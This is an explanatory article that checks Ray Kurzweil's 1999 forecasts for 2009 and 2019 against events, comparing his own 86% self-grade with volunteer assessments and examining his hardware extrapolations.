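# How accurate were Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 and 2019?

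## How did Kurzweil arrive at his forecasts, and did computing power grow as he expected?

In 1999 the American inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a book about what would follow once computers became as powerful as human brains. Four of its chapters, titled 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, describe life in those years in the present tense. Readers can now check a few hundred of his statements about 2009 and 2019 against what happened, but they disagree about the results. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counted 86% of his 2009 predictions as correct or nearly so. Volunteers organised by the AI-safety researcher Stuart Armstrong put the figure below half, and they scored the 2019 predictions much lower.

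Much of that dispute is about what words such as "common" and "most" mean. But Kurzweil's forecasts of raw computing power are numerical, and he derived most of his other forecasts from them.

### The inventor and his book

Kurzweil came to forecasting through his work as an inventor. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he built a "computer-like device" for a school science fair in 1960, when he was twelve. His first company made a machine that read print aloud to blind people. The musician Stevie Wonder was an early customer, and their friendship led Kurzweil into synthesizers, according to *'Human' machines*, The Christian Science Monitor's 1999 review of the book. Another of his companies sold speech-recognition software. Kurzweil says that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, so he began collecting data on how fast technologies improved in order to design products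 for the world that would exist when they were ready.

Each dated chapter has headings such as "Education", "Disabilities" and "Warfare", and ends with a conversation between Kurzweil and Molly, an imagined reader who reports back from that year. In the 2009 chapter, she tells him that his predictions have done "not very well" and that the translating telephones are "constantly screwing up". A Time Line at the back summarizes the main predictions, sometimes with different numbers.

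### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's central thesis, the law of accelerating returns, is that the price-performance and capacity of information technologies grow exponentially, and that the exponential growth rate itself increases. Price-performance is the amount of computation a fixed sum of money buys, which he measures in calculations per second per $1,000.

Kurzweil derives the law from a broader claim about evolving processes. He argues that in any such process, each advance supplies tools for the next, so the time between important events shrinks. Life took billions of years to produce the first cells and only tens of millions to diversify the primates. He sees technology as continuing evolution "by other means" and speeding up for the same reason. Engineers drew the first computers on paper, and by the 1990s they were using existing computers to design new ones.

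This derivation is weak. Which events count as important depends on who draws up the list, and the blog Future and Cosmos objects that almost all animal phyla appeared in one burst about 540 million years ago, which does not fit a pattern of steadily shrinking gaps. A general tendency to speed up also does not determine how long a doubling takes.

Kurzweil charted 49 computing machines from 1900 to 1998 by calculations per second per $1,000, on a vertical axis marked in powers of ten, where exponential growth appears as a straight line. Five of the machines were mechanical, three used electrical relays, eleven used vacuum tubes, twelve used separate transistors and eighteen used integrated circuits. The curve he fitted was nearly straight, with a slight upward bend. Computing speed doubled every three years at the start of the century, every two years in the 1950s and 1960s, and every year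 by the end.

Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only the last eighteen machines. Kurzweil expected it to fail by about 2020, when the insulating layers in a transistor would be a few atoms thick. He thought another technology would then take over from the flat silicon chip and continue the trend. He inferred this from four earlier changes of technology, writing that "each new paradigm came along just when needed".

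The engineer Dan Luu, whose own check of a list of Kurzweil's predictions gave an accuracy of 7%, criticizes Kurzweil's curve-fitting. Luu says Kurzweil took points from the history of silicon chips, added one very old point from before silicon, and fitted what looks like a cubic, which the old point forces upwards in the future. The chart in the 1999 book differs from this description, since 31 of its 49 machines use technology older than the integrated circuit and its curve is a fourth-order polynomial. Luu's general concern still applies, because a curve with several bends is a poor guide to anything beyond its last data point. The chart's first data point is also odd, because it is Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design from the 1840s that Kurzweil himself says never worked.

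Kurzweil's endnotes show that he made his forecasts by taking a machine on sale in 1997 or 1998 and doubling its speed every twelve months, not by reading them off that curve. The forecasts therefore depend on the twelve-month doubling time, and Luu has a better objection to that assumption. Kurzweil extrapolated the trend without considering the mechanism behind it. Chips had sped up partly because smaller transistors could switch faster without producing more heat per unit of area, which is known as Dennard scaling. Semiconductor engineers of the time widely expected this to end and wiring delays between transistors to become the bottleneck, so that shrinking transistors would no longer bring the same gains in speed. Luu recalls that undergraduate courses covered the point.

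### From cheap computation to social change

Most of the book's predictions concern products and habits, which Kurzweil infers from his forecasts of computing power. Recognising speech takes a lot of computation, so he expects people to dictate most of their text once computation is cheap. Once software can both recognise speech and translate it, he expects telephones to offer translation. Since nearly every industry uses computers, he expects falling computer prices to lower prices elsewhere.

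Each of these steps requires more than improvements in computing price-performance. Somebody has to write the software. Kurzweil concedes this in his prologue, where he calls the software of intelligence "equally important". He hoped to get it by scanning a brain and copying its circuits, or by training very large neural networks. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, AI Impacts' summary of his 2005 sequel, likewise says he appears to agree that machines would need substantial software progress. Customers also have to want the product, which for dictation means preferring to talk aloud in a shared office. Some products also need regulators' approval or public works. For example, the self-driving cars in Kurzweil's glossary steer by special sensors in the roads, which a government would have to install first.

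### The brain in calculations per second

To say when a computer would match a brain, Kurzweil needed the brain's speed in the same units. He multiplied three rough numbers:

100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second per connection = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

That is 20 million billion. (The Christian Science Monitor printed "20 billion", which is too low by a factor of a million.) From here on, "brain-equivalent computing" means hardware of this speed. The estimate treats each connection as a simple calculator and leaves out whatever else happens inside a neuron. Kurzweil allowed for an error of "one or two orders of magnitude" when he compared brains with the computers of his day, but he did not include this margin in his dated forecasts.

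There were three main hardware forecasts:

- In 2009 a $1,000 personal computer performs about a trillion calculations per second.
- In 2009 the top supercomputers reach brain-equivalent speed.
- In 2019 a consumer can afford brain-equivalent computing.

### The $1,000 computer of 2009

Kurzweil based his forecast of a trillion calculations per second for a 2009 computer on two projections. The first started from a 1998 personal computer, which executed about 150 million instructions per second. Eleven doublings turn that into 300 billion, which he reduced to about 100 billion because an instruction does less work than a calculation. The second started from a specialised "neural computer" of 1997, a machine for simulating networks of neurons, which performed 1 billion calculations per second per $1,000. Twelve doublings make that 4 trillion. He assumed that a quarter of a 2009 computer's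 work would be neural, which gives a trillion. The first projection alone would have given a tenth of that.

Something like this did happen, but for video games rather than neural networks. Kurzweil graded the forecast correct based on graphics cards. Nvidia's GTX 280 cost about $500 and peaked at 0.9 trillion calculations per second, ATI's 4870X2 reached 2 trillion for a similar price, and the rest of the computer cost another $500. The main processor in such a computer performed tens of billions of calculations per second, not far from his lower projection.

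The grade depends on numerical precision, because chips perform more calculations per second when each number uses fewer bits. Kurzweil's figures for the cards are peaks in single precision (32 bits), which suits graphics. In double precision (64 bits), the usual format for scientific work, the GTX 280 drops below 80 billion calculations per second and the ATI card to about 480 billion. Since Kurzweil's forecast didn't specify a precision, and simulated neurons need little, "correct" is a fair grade for computers with a suitable graphics card.

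### The 20-petaflop supercomputer

Kurzweil estimated that the fastest supercomputers were 20,000 times as powerful as a $1,000 computer. He therefore multiplied his figure for the $1,000 computer, one trillion calculations per second, by 20,000. The result was 20 petaflops (a petaflop is a quadrillion calculations per second), which was also his estimate for the brain.

The fastest supercomputer in TOP500's *November 2009* list (2009) was Jaguar, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It ran at 1.75 petaflops on Linpack, a benchmark that involves solving a large system of linear equations in double precision, and had a theoretical peak of 2.3 petaflops. Kurzweil's forecast was therefore eleven times the benchmark speed and nearly nine times the theoretical peak.

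Kurzweil's supercomputer forecast fails whichever precision is used for the personal computer, but the choice changes the ratio between the two machines. Jaguar was only 1,750 times as fast as a personal computer performing a trillion calculations per second, far below the 20,000 Kurzweil assumed. Measuring the GTX 280 in double precision too raises the ratio to about 22,000, close to his assumption, but the personal computer then falls short of a trillion calculations per second by a factor of about thirteen.

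*Newsweek*'s Daniel Lyons cited this forecast as an example of predictions that were "wildly, laughably wrong", in a passage that Gizmodo's *Can Ray Kurzweil's Rosy Predictions Stand Up to Fact-Checking* quotes. Kurzweil replied, in Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil Responds to Newsweek*, that IBM was already building a 20-petaflop machine called Sequoia and would switch it on in 2012. He graded the forecast "essentially correct", his term for a prediction that was not yet true at the end of 2009 but that he expected to come true within a few years.

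He was right about Sequoia. It took first place in TOP500's *June 2012* list (2012) with 16.32 petaflops on Linpack. The "20 petaflops" was its theoretical peak; no machine sustained that speed on the benchmark until China's Tianhe-2 in June 2013. "Laughably" is too strong for a forecast that came true two and a half to three and a half years late, depending on the measure. The fastest machine of late 1998 ran at about 1.3 trillion calculations per second. Reaching 20 petaflops by 2009 would have taken nearly fourteen doublings, and slightly more than ten had happened by then. Still, Kurzweil's forecast was for 2009, and it was wrong. Sequoia is also weak evidence about price-performance, because the speed of a supercomputer depends on how much a government will spend. HPCwire's *TOP500 Gets Dressed Up with New Blue Genes* (2012) reported that the United States bought this one mainly to simulate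 its nuclear weapons.

Kurzweil also predicted that people would harvest idle computers on the internet to create virtual supercomputers "with human brain hardware capacity". He marked this correct in 2010, but the examples he cited don't support that grade. His best example, the protein-folding project Folding@home, ran at 3.874 petaflops, about a fifth of the 20 petaflops he estimated for the brain. He credited two other volunteer projects with "1,382 petaflops" but ranked them below Folding@home, so the comma should presumably be a decimal point. Of the systems he cited, only Google's might have reached 20 petaflops. An analyst put it at 20 to 100, but Google's servers were not idle computers harvested over the internet.

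### A brain on a consumer's budget in 2019

Kurzweil prices the brain-equivalent computer of 2019 at $4,000, in 1999 dollars, in the chapter itself, but at $1,000 in the Time Line. His endnote gives a calculation only for the higher price. It starts from the neural computer of 1997, which performed 2 billion calculations per second for $2,000, and doubles that speed 22 times to reach 8 million billion, or 16 million billion for $4,000. By the same calculation, a $1,000 machine would have only a fifth of the brain's computing capacity, so the $4,000 version is the fairer test.

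Even that version implies a 5,000-fold rise in computing power per dollar, from 10^12 calculations per second per $1,000 in 2009 to 2 × 10^16 per $4,000 in 2019, or one doubling about every ten months. This is faster than the twelve-month doubling Kurzweil assumed, because he counted a quarter of the 2009 machine's work as neural and all of the 2019 machine's.

With inflation, $4,000 in 1999 was worth about $6,000 in 2019. Future and Cosmos compares the forecast with an Apple iMac Pro that cost over $10,000 and performed 11 trillion calculations per second, and finds that the iMac fell short by a factor of about 1,000, though dividing the two speeds gives 1,800. But an iMac is poor value for raw arithmetic, and graphics cards came closer to Kurzweil's forecast. Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti, at $1,000 to $1,200, performed about 13.4 trillion calculations per second in single precision and about 108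 trillion in half precision (16 bits), on the matrix multiplications that neural networks use. The $6,000 budget would roughly cover four of these cards and a computer to hold them.

The size of this shortfall depends as much on the estimate of the brain's computing power as on the cards. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith compared several methods of estimation. He judged it more likely than not that 10^15 calculations per second, a twentieth of Kurzweil's figure, would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software. He put the probability that more than 10^21 are needed, 50,000 times Kurzweil's figure, at below one in ten. The table compares the four cards of 2019, and three of Nvidia's RTX 5090 cards, with the two central estimates. The RTX 5090 launched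 in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999.

| Cards within $4,000 (1999 dollars) | Precision | Calculations per second | Against Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 | Against Carlsmith's 10^15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four RTX 2080 Ti (2019) | single | 5.4 × 10^13 | 370 times too slow | 19 times too slow |
| Four RTX 2080 Ti (2019) | half | 4.3 × 10^14 | 46 times too slow | 2.3 times too slow |
| Three RTX 5090 (2025) | single | 3.1 × 10^14 | 64 times too slow | 3 times too slow |
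| Three RTX 5090 (2025) | half | 1.3 × 10^15 | 16 times too slow | fast enough |

Kurzweil's date for affordable brain-equivalent hardware was only a few years early if we use Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain and measure hardware performance in half precision. By Kurzweil's own estimate of the brain's computing power, affordable hardware was still well short in 2025.

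A lower estimate of the brain's computing power does not change the growth rate. Between 2009 and 2019, the computation that $1,000 would buy rose about 13-fold in single precision, or about 108-fold if the switch to half precision counts as progress, while Kurzweil's forecasts required a 5,000-fold rise. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu's *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022) found that computation per dollar doubled about every two and a half years across 470 graphics cards from 2006 to 2021. At that pace, the 46-fold gap in 2019 would take until about 2033 to close.

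## What did he predict for 2009, and why did he count 86% as correct?

Only three of the 147 statements that Kurzweil graded for 2009 are about the speed of computers. The others describe what people carry, how they write, what happens in schools and hospitals, how the economy has done and how armies fight. He graded each statement correct, essentially correct, partially correct or wrong, and his 86% combines the first two grades.

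Many of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 are true on any reading. He wrote that "individuals primarily use portable computers", and worldwide laptop sales overtook desktop sales in the third quarter of 2008, by 38.6 million to 38.5 million. He also expected wireless internet access, downloadable music and college courses taught at a distance. Most of the disputes are about the statements surrounding these predictions.

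### Computers on the body

Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", including rings and earrings, and he graded this correct. His examples include phones in shirt pockets, iPods worn on sleeves and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. But a phone in a pocket is not embedded in the shirt. He also mentions computers in hearing aids, which are neither clothing nor jewelry, and health monitors woven into underwear, which were embedded in clothing but were rare.

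Kurzweil also wrote in the chapter that "people typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies", networked with one another. He called this essentially correct. To get near twelve, he imagined someone at a desk and counted the phone, camera, iPod, headset, notebook and printer. He also noted that chips were starting to have two, four or eight cores (processing units) and counted each core as a computer, so one eight-core chip would supply two thirds of the dozen.

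John Rennie, a former editor in chief of *Scientific American*, objected to this statement in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). He was willing to count phones and music players as computers, but he asked how many people carried more than a dozen of them, and how many of them were networked, apart from a phone and its wireless earpiece.

Counting embedded chips is more reasonable for the prediction that the average household would have more than a hundred computers, because the book says that most of them are inside appliances. Kurzweil cites an estimate of about 30 per home, plus about three dozen per car. That makes about 66 for a household with one car and about a hundred with two, so the rating "essentially correct" is fair.

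He also graded "Most portable computers do not have keyboards" as correct, counting music players, cameras and game players. He defended this by citing the book's context, which describes devices that make phone calls, access the Web and provide directions. But that context weakens his case, because most music players and cameras of 2009 did none of those things, and the BlackBerry, which did, was known for its keyboard.

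### Dictation and translation

The chapter contains three statements about dictating text, and Kurzweil graded each differently. He marked "The majority of text is created using continuous speech recognition" partially correct, but marked a nearly identical claim, "most textual language is created by speaking", wrong. He marked "Writers use voice-activated word processing" correct, and with no number of writers specified, a popular product is enough to make that statement true.

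Kurzweil based the partial credit for the first statement on Dragon Dictation, an iPhone app released in December 2009. He conceded that people did not dictate most text, and thought they probably still wouldn't in several years but might within ten.

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 a translating telephone, which lets you speak English while your Japanese friend hears Japanese, would be "commonly used for many language pairs". He graded this essentially correct. Two products had reached phones by the end of that year: Jibbigo, an iPhone app for Spanish and English, and an Arabic translator from Sakhr Software. Jibbigo's Japanese version followed in 2010. Kurzweil argued that he had predicted "commonly used", not ubiquitous, and that Jibbigo became the top iPhone app in Japan within days of its launch there. But that ranking came after 2009, and it shows only that people were buying the app,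 not that they commonly talked through it.

A similar prediction under the heading "Disabilities" was that "listening machines" would translate speech in real time and be "commonly used by hearing people as well". Kurzweil marked it fully correct, again because of Jibbigo.

He sometimes read "common" more strictly. He gave only partial credit for the forecast that deaf people would commonly use portable machines to transcribe speech, because their use by the deaf was "not yet 'common'". He did the same for the forecast that educational software would be a common means of learning, because it was "not yet ubiquitous". He therefore didn't apply a fixed meaning of the word, and the stricter reading sometimes lowered his score.

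### Schools, disability and medicine

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 both younger and older students would usually own a computer, in the form of a thin tablet that weighed less than a pound. He later called this essentially correct and said the main shortfall was weight, since Apple's iPad weighed 1.5 pounds. The iPad did not go on sale until 2010. As evidence of ownership, he cited a survey in which 97% of American undergraduates had a computer, but that figure does not cover younger students.

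Kurzweil was just as generous in grading his prediction about teachers. He had said that by 2009 schools would rely increasingly on software for instruction, leaving teachers to attend mainly to motivation, well-being and socialization. He graded this essentially correct, partly because a review of the British primary curriculum had recommended more teaching of computer skills. But teaching computer skills is different from teaching with software, and a human usually does it. Rennie asked whether anyone would recognise the schools Kurzweil had predicted.

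Kurzweil did best with reading machines for the blind. He predicted "palm-sized devices" that could read books, signs and displays aloud, and in 2008 his own company released the K-NFB Reader Mobile, which did this on a cell phone. He had worked on such machines for three decades, so he knew what was feasible and could build it.

He was less successful with "walking machines", computer-controlled devices that "enable paraplegic persons to walk and climb stairs", though he graded this prediction correct. His main example, the iBot, is a wheelchair that climbs stairs and raises its user to eye level, but it does not enable the user to walk. The Japanese robot suit HAL amplifies weak signals from the wearer's own muscles, so it works only if some signal reaches those muscles. The closest match on his list is eLEGS, an exoskeleton that lets wheelchair users walk, but its makers did not unveil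 it until October 2010.

In medicine, he predicted that "bioengineered treatments have reduced the toll from cancer, heart disease" and other conditions. He graded this correct because American death rates had fallen. Cancer deaths, for example, fell from 200.7 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 178.2 in 2007. These figures don't show that bioengineering was the reason. Kurzweil credits better imaging for much of the improvement, and says the effect of the new gene-based cancer drugs would appear in statistics only after 2007.

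Some of the predictions did not specify a quantity, and Kurzweil used this to defend them. He argued that "Lifetime patient records are maintained in computer databases" was correct because he had not said that this was common. In 2008, about 38% of American office-based physicians used a full or partial electronic record system.

### The economy, war and art

Two of the three statements Kurzweil marked wrong are in the business section, and the third is the one about speaking most text. In one of the business statements, he wrote that "intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel", with sensors to guide the car while its driver relaxes. He judged this "about ten years off" and pointed to Google's self-driving cars, which had covered 140,000 miles. But those cars carried their own sensors, so the progress he cited was towards a different technology.

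The other was that "a company west of the Mississippi and north of the Mason-Dixon Line" would be worth over a trillion dollars. He meant Microsoft, then worth a quarter of that, and said the prediction was partly a joke. PetroChina, which is based in Beijing, had briefly passed a trillion in 2007. Kurzweil noted that Beijing is, in a sense, west of the Mississippi, but he didn't count the prediction as correct. Microsoft passed a trillion in 2019.

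His grade for economic growth is much harder to accept. The book says that "despite occasional corrections", the ten years to 2009 had seen "continuous economic expansion and prosperity". Kurzweil marked this "clearly correct" because American output after inflation grew by about a fifth over the decade and fell only in 2009. But by his own table, output per person fell in both 2008 and 2009 and ended below its 2005 level. Those falls came during the deepest American recession since the Second World War, which hardly counts as an occasional correction.

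Kurzweil also graded "Warfare is dominated by unmanned intelligent airborne devices" as "correct". The number of American military drones had risen from 167 in 2001 to about 5,500 in 2009, so he was right about the direction, and he predicted it when there were few drones. But only 223 of them were Predators or Reapers, the advanced models he singles out, and these were flying 34 surveillance patrols a day over Iraq and Afghanistan. Drones had a large role in the two wars but hardly dominated them, since both also involved a great many soldiers on the ground. He also predicted that many of the "flying weapons" would be no bigger than small birds, and graded this essentially correct. The small drone in service, the Raven-B, had a wingspan of 4.5 feet and carried cameras.

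In the arts, Kurzweil counted "Human musicians routinely jam with cybernetic musicians" as correct because keyboards and programs such as Apple's GarageBand could play an accompaniment. Whether that makes the software a musician is subjective. He also marked as correct his prediction that most visual art is a collaboration between artists and "their intelligent art software", citing examples such as automatic red-eye removal in photographs.

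### From 108 predictions to 147

People started checking these forecasts before 2009 ended. *Disappointment in the Future* (2009), a blog post, reproduced a list of them from an internet forum and commented that it was "not looking good". In January 2010 Michael Anissimov, of the website Accelerating Future, named seven that seemed to have failed. According to IEEE Spectrum, Kurzweil replied that it was wrong to single out seven when he had made 108. He said 89 of these were entirely correct, 13 essentially correct, 3 partially correct, 2 about ten years off and 1 "just wrong". By that count, 94.4% were correct or essentially correct.

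Kurzweil had a point about selection, because a list of failures can't give a success rate. Even if all seven predictions Anissimov listed were wrong, the other 101 of the 108 could still have been true. Finding the rate requires grading every prediction, and Kurzweil did that in the report he dated October 2010, which divides the same chapter into 147 statements.

| Section of the 2009 chapter | Statements | Correct | Essentially correct | Partially correct | Wrong |
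|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The computer itself | 26 | 19 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Education | 21 | 14 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Disabilities | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Communication | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Business and economics | 19 | 12 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Politics and society | 9 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The arts | 20 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Warfare | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Health and medicine | 11 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Philosophy | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
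| Total | 147 | 115 | 12 | 17 | 3 |

The new count lowered his score from 94% to 86%, mainly because the number of partially correct statements rose from 3 to 17. So he did not divide the text more finely just to look better. How he divided it still affects the score, because every statement counts equally. Three separate statements say that virtual reality does not yet offer a good sense of touch, and all three are correct, but a whole paragraph about talking software assistants, including an opinion poll on the favourites, counts once, as partially correct.

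Grading every statement also leaves the grader free to choose how to interpret each one and which evidence to count. Kurzweil says his 115 correct predictions were true by the end of 2009. One is that phone calls routinely include high-resolution moving images. As evidence, he cites Skype video calls, mostly between computers, and the iPhone's FaceTime, which Apple introduced in June 2010. He also notes that most American wireless carriers did not yet offer video calling.

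### Does it matter if a prediction is a few years late?

Kurzweil defends the "essentially correct" grade by saying that he specified his predictions "by decades (not years)". This defense has some merit, since the chapters are ten years apart and something that happened in 2012 is closer to the 2009 chapter than to the 2019 one, but the book does give a year.

He adds that his critics say he is off by decades or centuries, or that what he predicts will never happen, but never that he is off by just a few years. His example is a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on whether, by 2029, a computer will pass the Turing test by passing for human in conversation. In a film Kurzweil made, the machine fails in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kapor wins the money, and Kurzweil asks whose vision of the future was right.

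That is a good reply to somebody who said "never", but Kapor's bet commits him only to "not by 2029", and the mention of centuries comes from Kurzweil. Dates also mattered to Kurzweil, who took up forecasting to time his own products. Rennie used this against him, arguing that anyone who believed the book and built a business around self-driving cars or live speech translation in the following decade could have been in trouble.

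For some forecasts, "a few years" also turned out to be optimistic. Looking back at the 2009 and 2019 predictions, a commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, a page about the volunteers' grading, thought that dependable speech recognition and translation apps for ordinary conversation had "really only" arrived "within the last few years". The commenter still gave Kurzweil credit for them, because nobody extrapolating from the speech software of 1999 would have expected such progress.

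The argument about lateness affects only 12 of the 147 statements. Rejecting it for all 12 lowers Kurzweil's score from 86% to 78%, still far above the volunteers' figure of less than half. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about how to interpret the wording of the 115 statements he called simply correct.

### Rennie's and Knapp's criticisms

Rennie wrote his article before seeing the longer self-assessment. He argued that Kurzweil's clearest successes were unoriginal and that most of the other predictions had so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable".

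His main example of the first complaint comes from an earlier Kurzweil book. Admirers credit Kurzweil with foreseeing the public internet in 1990, but the French were already buying train tickets and exchanging messages in the 1980s on Minitel, a state-backed network of home terminals. *The New York Times* reported almost three million terminals in 1987. This shows Kurzweil was not the first to have the idea, but a forecast can be accurate without being original. Originality matters when judging how hard a correct forecast was to make, and predicting that portable computers would get lighter took little skill.

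The complaint about loopholes is stronger. In 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that "by 2010 computers will disappear" into clothing and surroundings. If he meant it literally, he was wrong. If he meant that phones and other small devices would take over the work of computers, this was already happening, and people in the audience probably had such devices in their pockets. Rennie found the same kind of loophole in the 1999 book, which formally predicts only that bioengineered treatments will reduce the toll from cancer. Molly, the imagined reader, reports from 2009 that the treatments have eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer, but Kurzweil answers that he wasn't willing to predict that, so he could take credit for either outcome.

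Rennie also disputed the claim that "three-dimensional chips are commonly used", which was one of Anissimov's seven. These chips stack circuits in layers, and Rennie described them as a niche product in 2010. Kurzweil replied to Anissimov that many if not most new semiconductors were already three-dimensional. In his October report he narrowed this to most image sensors and tiny mechanical devices, and quoted a forecast that chips with the newer type of vertical connection would reach 6% of the market by 2015. This evidence better supports the claim that the chips were in use than the claim that they were commonly used.

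In his reply to Rennie's article, Kurzweil focused heavily on the word "foolproof". IEEE Spectrum then admitted that an editor had added it after Rennie checked the text. The correction was warranted, but it doesn't affect the arguments about the chips or the loopholes.

In *Forbes* in March 2012, Alex Knapp reviewed the predictions for 2009 and found most of them wrong, according to The New Atlantis. Its favorite item was on the economy, where Knapp quoted Kurzweil as writing that advances in computing "have resulted in continued economic expansion", with falling prices spreading beyond the computer industry. The two men were grading partly different texts, because this sentence is not among the 147 that Kurzweil graded and lacks the phrase about "occasional corrections" on which his grade of "correct" depends.

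Kurzweil responded with his own analysis. *Ray Kurzweil claims 2009 predictions mostly inarguably accurate*, a news item about the exchange, reported that he claimed a success rate of about 80%. He told readers to remember the late 1990s, when there was no Wikipedia and mobile phones were primitive and expensive. Even the predictions that had not yet come true, such as self-driving cars, "were considered crazy and centuries away".

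This reply partly answers Rennie, because it is easy to call a forecast obvious once it has come true. It is a weaker answer to Knapp, who was checking whether the predictions held in 2009. Kurzweil also had to mark wrong the forecasts that best fit his description, such as self-driving cars and dictation replacing typing.

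## How did outside volunteers grade the 2009 predictions?

Stuart Armstrong first graded a small sample himself, in a 2012 post on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. He counted 63 paragraphs of predictions in the 2009 chapter and drew ten at random. He judged five at least partly true and four at least partly false. He could not classify the tenth, which included a claim that the underclass was stable in size. The underclass seemed to be growing by relative income but shrinking by educational attainment.

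Ten paragraphs are few, so Armstrong worked out which accuracy rates they made plausible. He assumed that each prediction had the same probability p of being true, and that before grading any value of p between 0 and 1 was equally likely. He counted the undecided paragraph as half a chance of a hit and half a chance of a miss, which makes the probability of each value of p proportional to

p⁵(1 − p)⁵ + p⁶(1 − p)⁴

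The mean of this distribution is about 54%, which Armstrong called excellent for a decade that included the September 11 attacks and a great recession. Kurzweil's 86% was at the 99th percentile. When Armstrong changed the undecided paragraph and one of the false ones to true, 86% was still at the 94th percentile.

This calculation depends on the ten grades, which other readers disputed. One commenter graded the same paragraphs and put Kurzweil's accuracy at 10–20%, because he required every part of a prediction to be basically right. For example, Armstrong marked a paragraph about software that people talk to as weakly true because it closely described Siri, which Apple released in October 2011. The commenter marked it false because such software rarely had an animated personality and using it was nothing like a video call with a person. Armstrong, who had thought he was being too harsh,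 replied that the disagreement was another sign of "how bloody subjective assessing these predictions is".

### Nine volunteers and 172 statements

For the full exercise, Armstrong divided the chapter into 172 statements and asked for volunteers on LessWrong and a Reddit forum about futurology. Eighteen people volunteered, and nine of them submitted assessments. According to his methods post for *Assessing Kurzweil*, he gave each assessor a separate random ordering of the statements to work through from the top. They graded on a five-point scale: 1 for true, 2 for weakly true, 3 for cannot decide, 4 for weakly false and 5 for false. One assessor, Olivia Schaefer, graded all 172 statements, while another stopped at ten. The nine assessors made 531 assessments in total, about three per statement.

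Armstrong told the assessors to count a statement as true if it held by 2011, because he thought Kurzweil had forced many predictions into a ten-year format. Like Kurzweil, they could accept products from 2010, such as the iPad, so lateness explains little of the gap between his score and theirs.

Armstrong was much stricter about wording. He told assessors that resolving unclear terms was perhaps the most important part of their job, and asked them to decide what "most" or "routinely" would have meant to a reader in 1999. He also told them not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt. His example was the prophecy "Two mighty towers will fall", which now seems to refer to September 11 but beforehand could equally have meant the decline of two institutions or a film of Tolkien's *The Two Towers*. As a practical test, he suggested asking whether somebody who believed the prediction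 in 1999 could have profited from it.

Assessors could not mark a statement down for being trivial. "Computers will get faster" would count as true.

| Grade | Assessments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Cannot decide | 58 | 11% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |

Armstrong published the results in January 2013 as 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. (Based on the counts in the table, the first figure is closer to 43%.) Schaefer alone made almost a third of the assessments, but giving each of the nine assessors equal weight changes the results by only about one percentage point.

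A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested that Kurzweil used "common" and "typical" more loosely than the commenter did. The commenter would call a thing "common" if seeing it were no surprise, and "typical" if not seeing it were a surprise. Kurzweil seemed to call a thing "typical" if seeing it were no surprise, and "common" if it was on sale at all, however expensive or rare. That fits his grade for the translating telephone, which he defended by citing an app that had only just gone on sale.

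A second group of about five volunteers graded the predictions more harshly. Malo Bourgon set up the same task for them on Youtopia, a website where volunteers earned points for good works. They made 204 assessments, of which 30% were true or weakly true and 57% were false or weakly false. These volunteers chose which statements to grade and could see the grades that others had already entered. They also didn't receive Armstrong's instruction to judge each statement separately, so a false sentence may have lowered the grade of a true one next to it. The nine assessors' figure is the better estimate, though in both groups fewer than half of the grades were true or weakly true.

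### One prediction or two?

Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, "primarily for long-distance travel", then added, "Local roads, though, are still predominantly conventional." Armstrong listed these as two separate predictions. One assessor marked the first false and the second true, but complained that the second was true only in a trivial sense. Those marks give Kurzweil 50% on the pair, but he would have scored zero if the two sentences had been counted as one prediction.

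Commenters disagreed about whether the split was right. One defended it because "A, though B" asserts two things, and B can be true when A isn't. Another replied that saying intelligent roads are mainly for long-distance travel already implies that local roads are ordinary, so the second sentence adds almost no information. The second argument is better. It was obvious in 1999 that local roads would stay conventional, and the sentence gets a point only because it qualifies a bolder claim that failed.

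Splitting predictions into separate statements can also lower a score. If three statements depend on a fourth that is false, a grader who splits them counts four errors where another might count one. But the number of statements can't explain most of the disagreement. Armstrong counted 172 statements, 25 more than Kurzweil. If all 25 had been false and the assessors had accepted Kurzweil's grades for the other 147, Kurzweil would still have scored 74%.

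### How reliable were the assessors?

Nine people from two internet forums are a small and self-selected panel. Armstrong tried to keep them independent. In the comments on *Checking Kurzweil's track record*, his call for volunteers, one reader thanked him for warning them about a link that would have unblinded them. Another said they had only a vague idea of Kurzweil's reputation and hadn't known he had made many predictions. But Armstrong could not verify what anyone had already read.

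Luu, the critic of Kurzweil's curve-fitting, objects that there were too few graders and that they picked statements arbitrarily. The first objection is fair, but the second applies to Youtopia and not to Armstrong's nine assessors, who departed from their random lists only three times in 531 assessments. Luu is right, though, that a share of assessments is not a share of predictions. The 42% is an average over grades, so we can't infer from it how many of the 172 statements most assessors would have called true.

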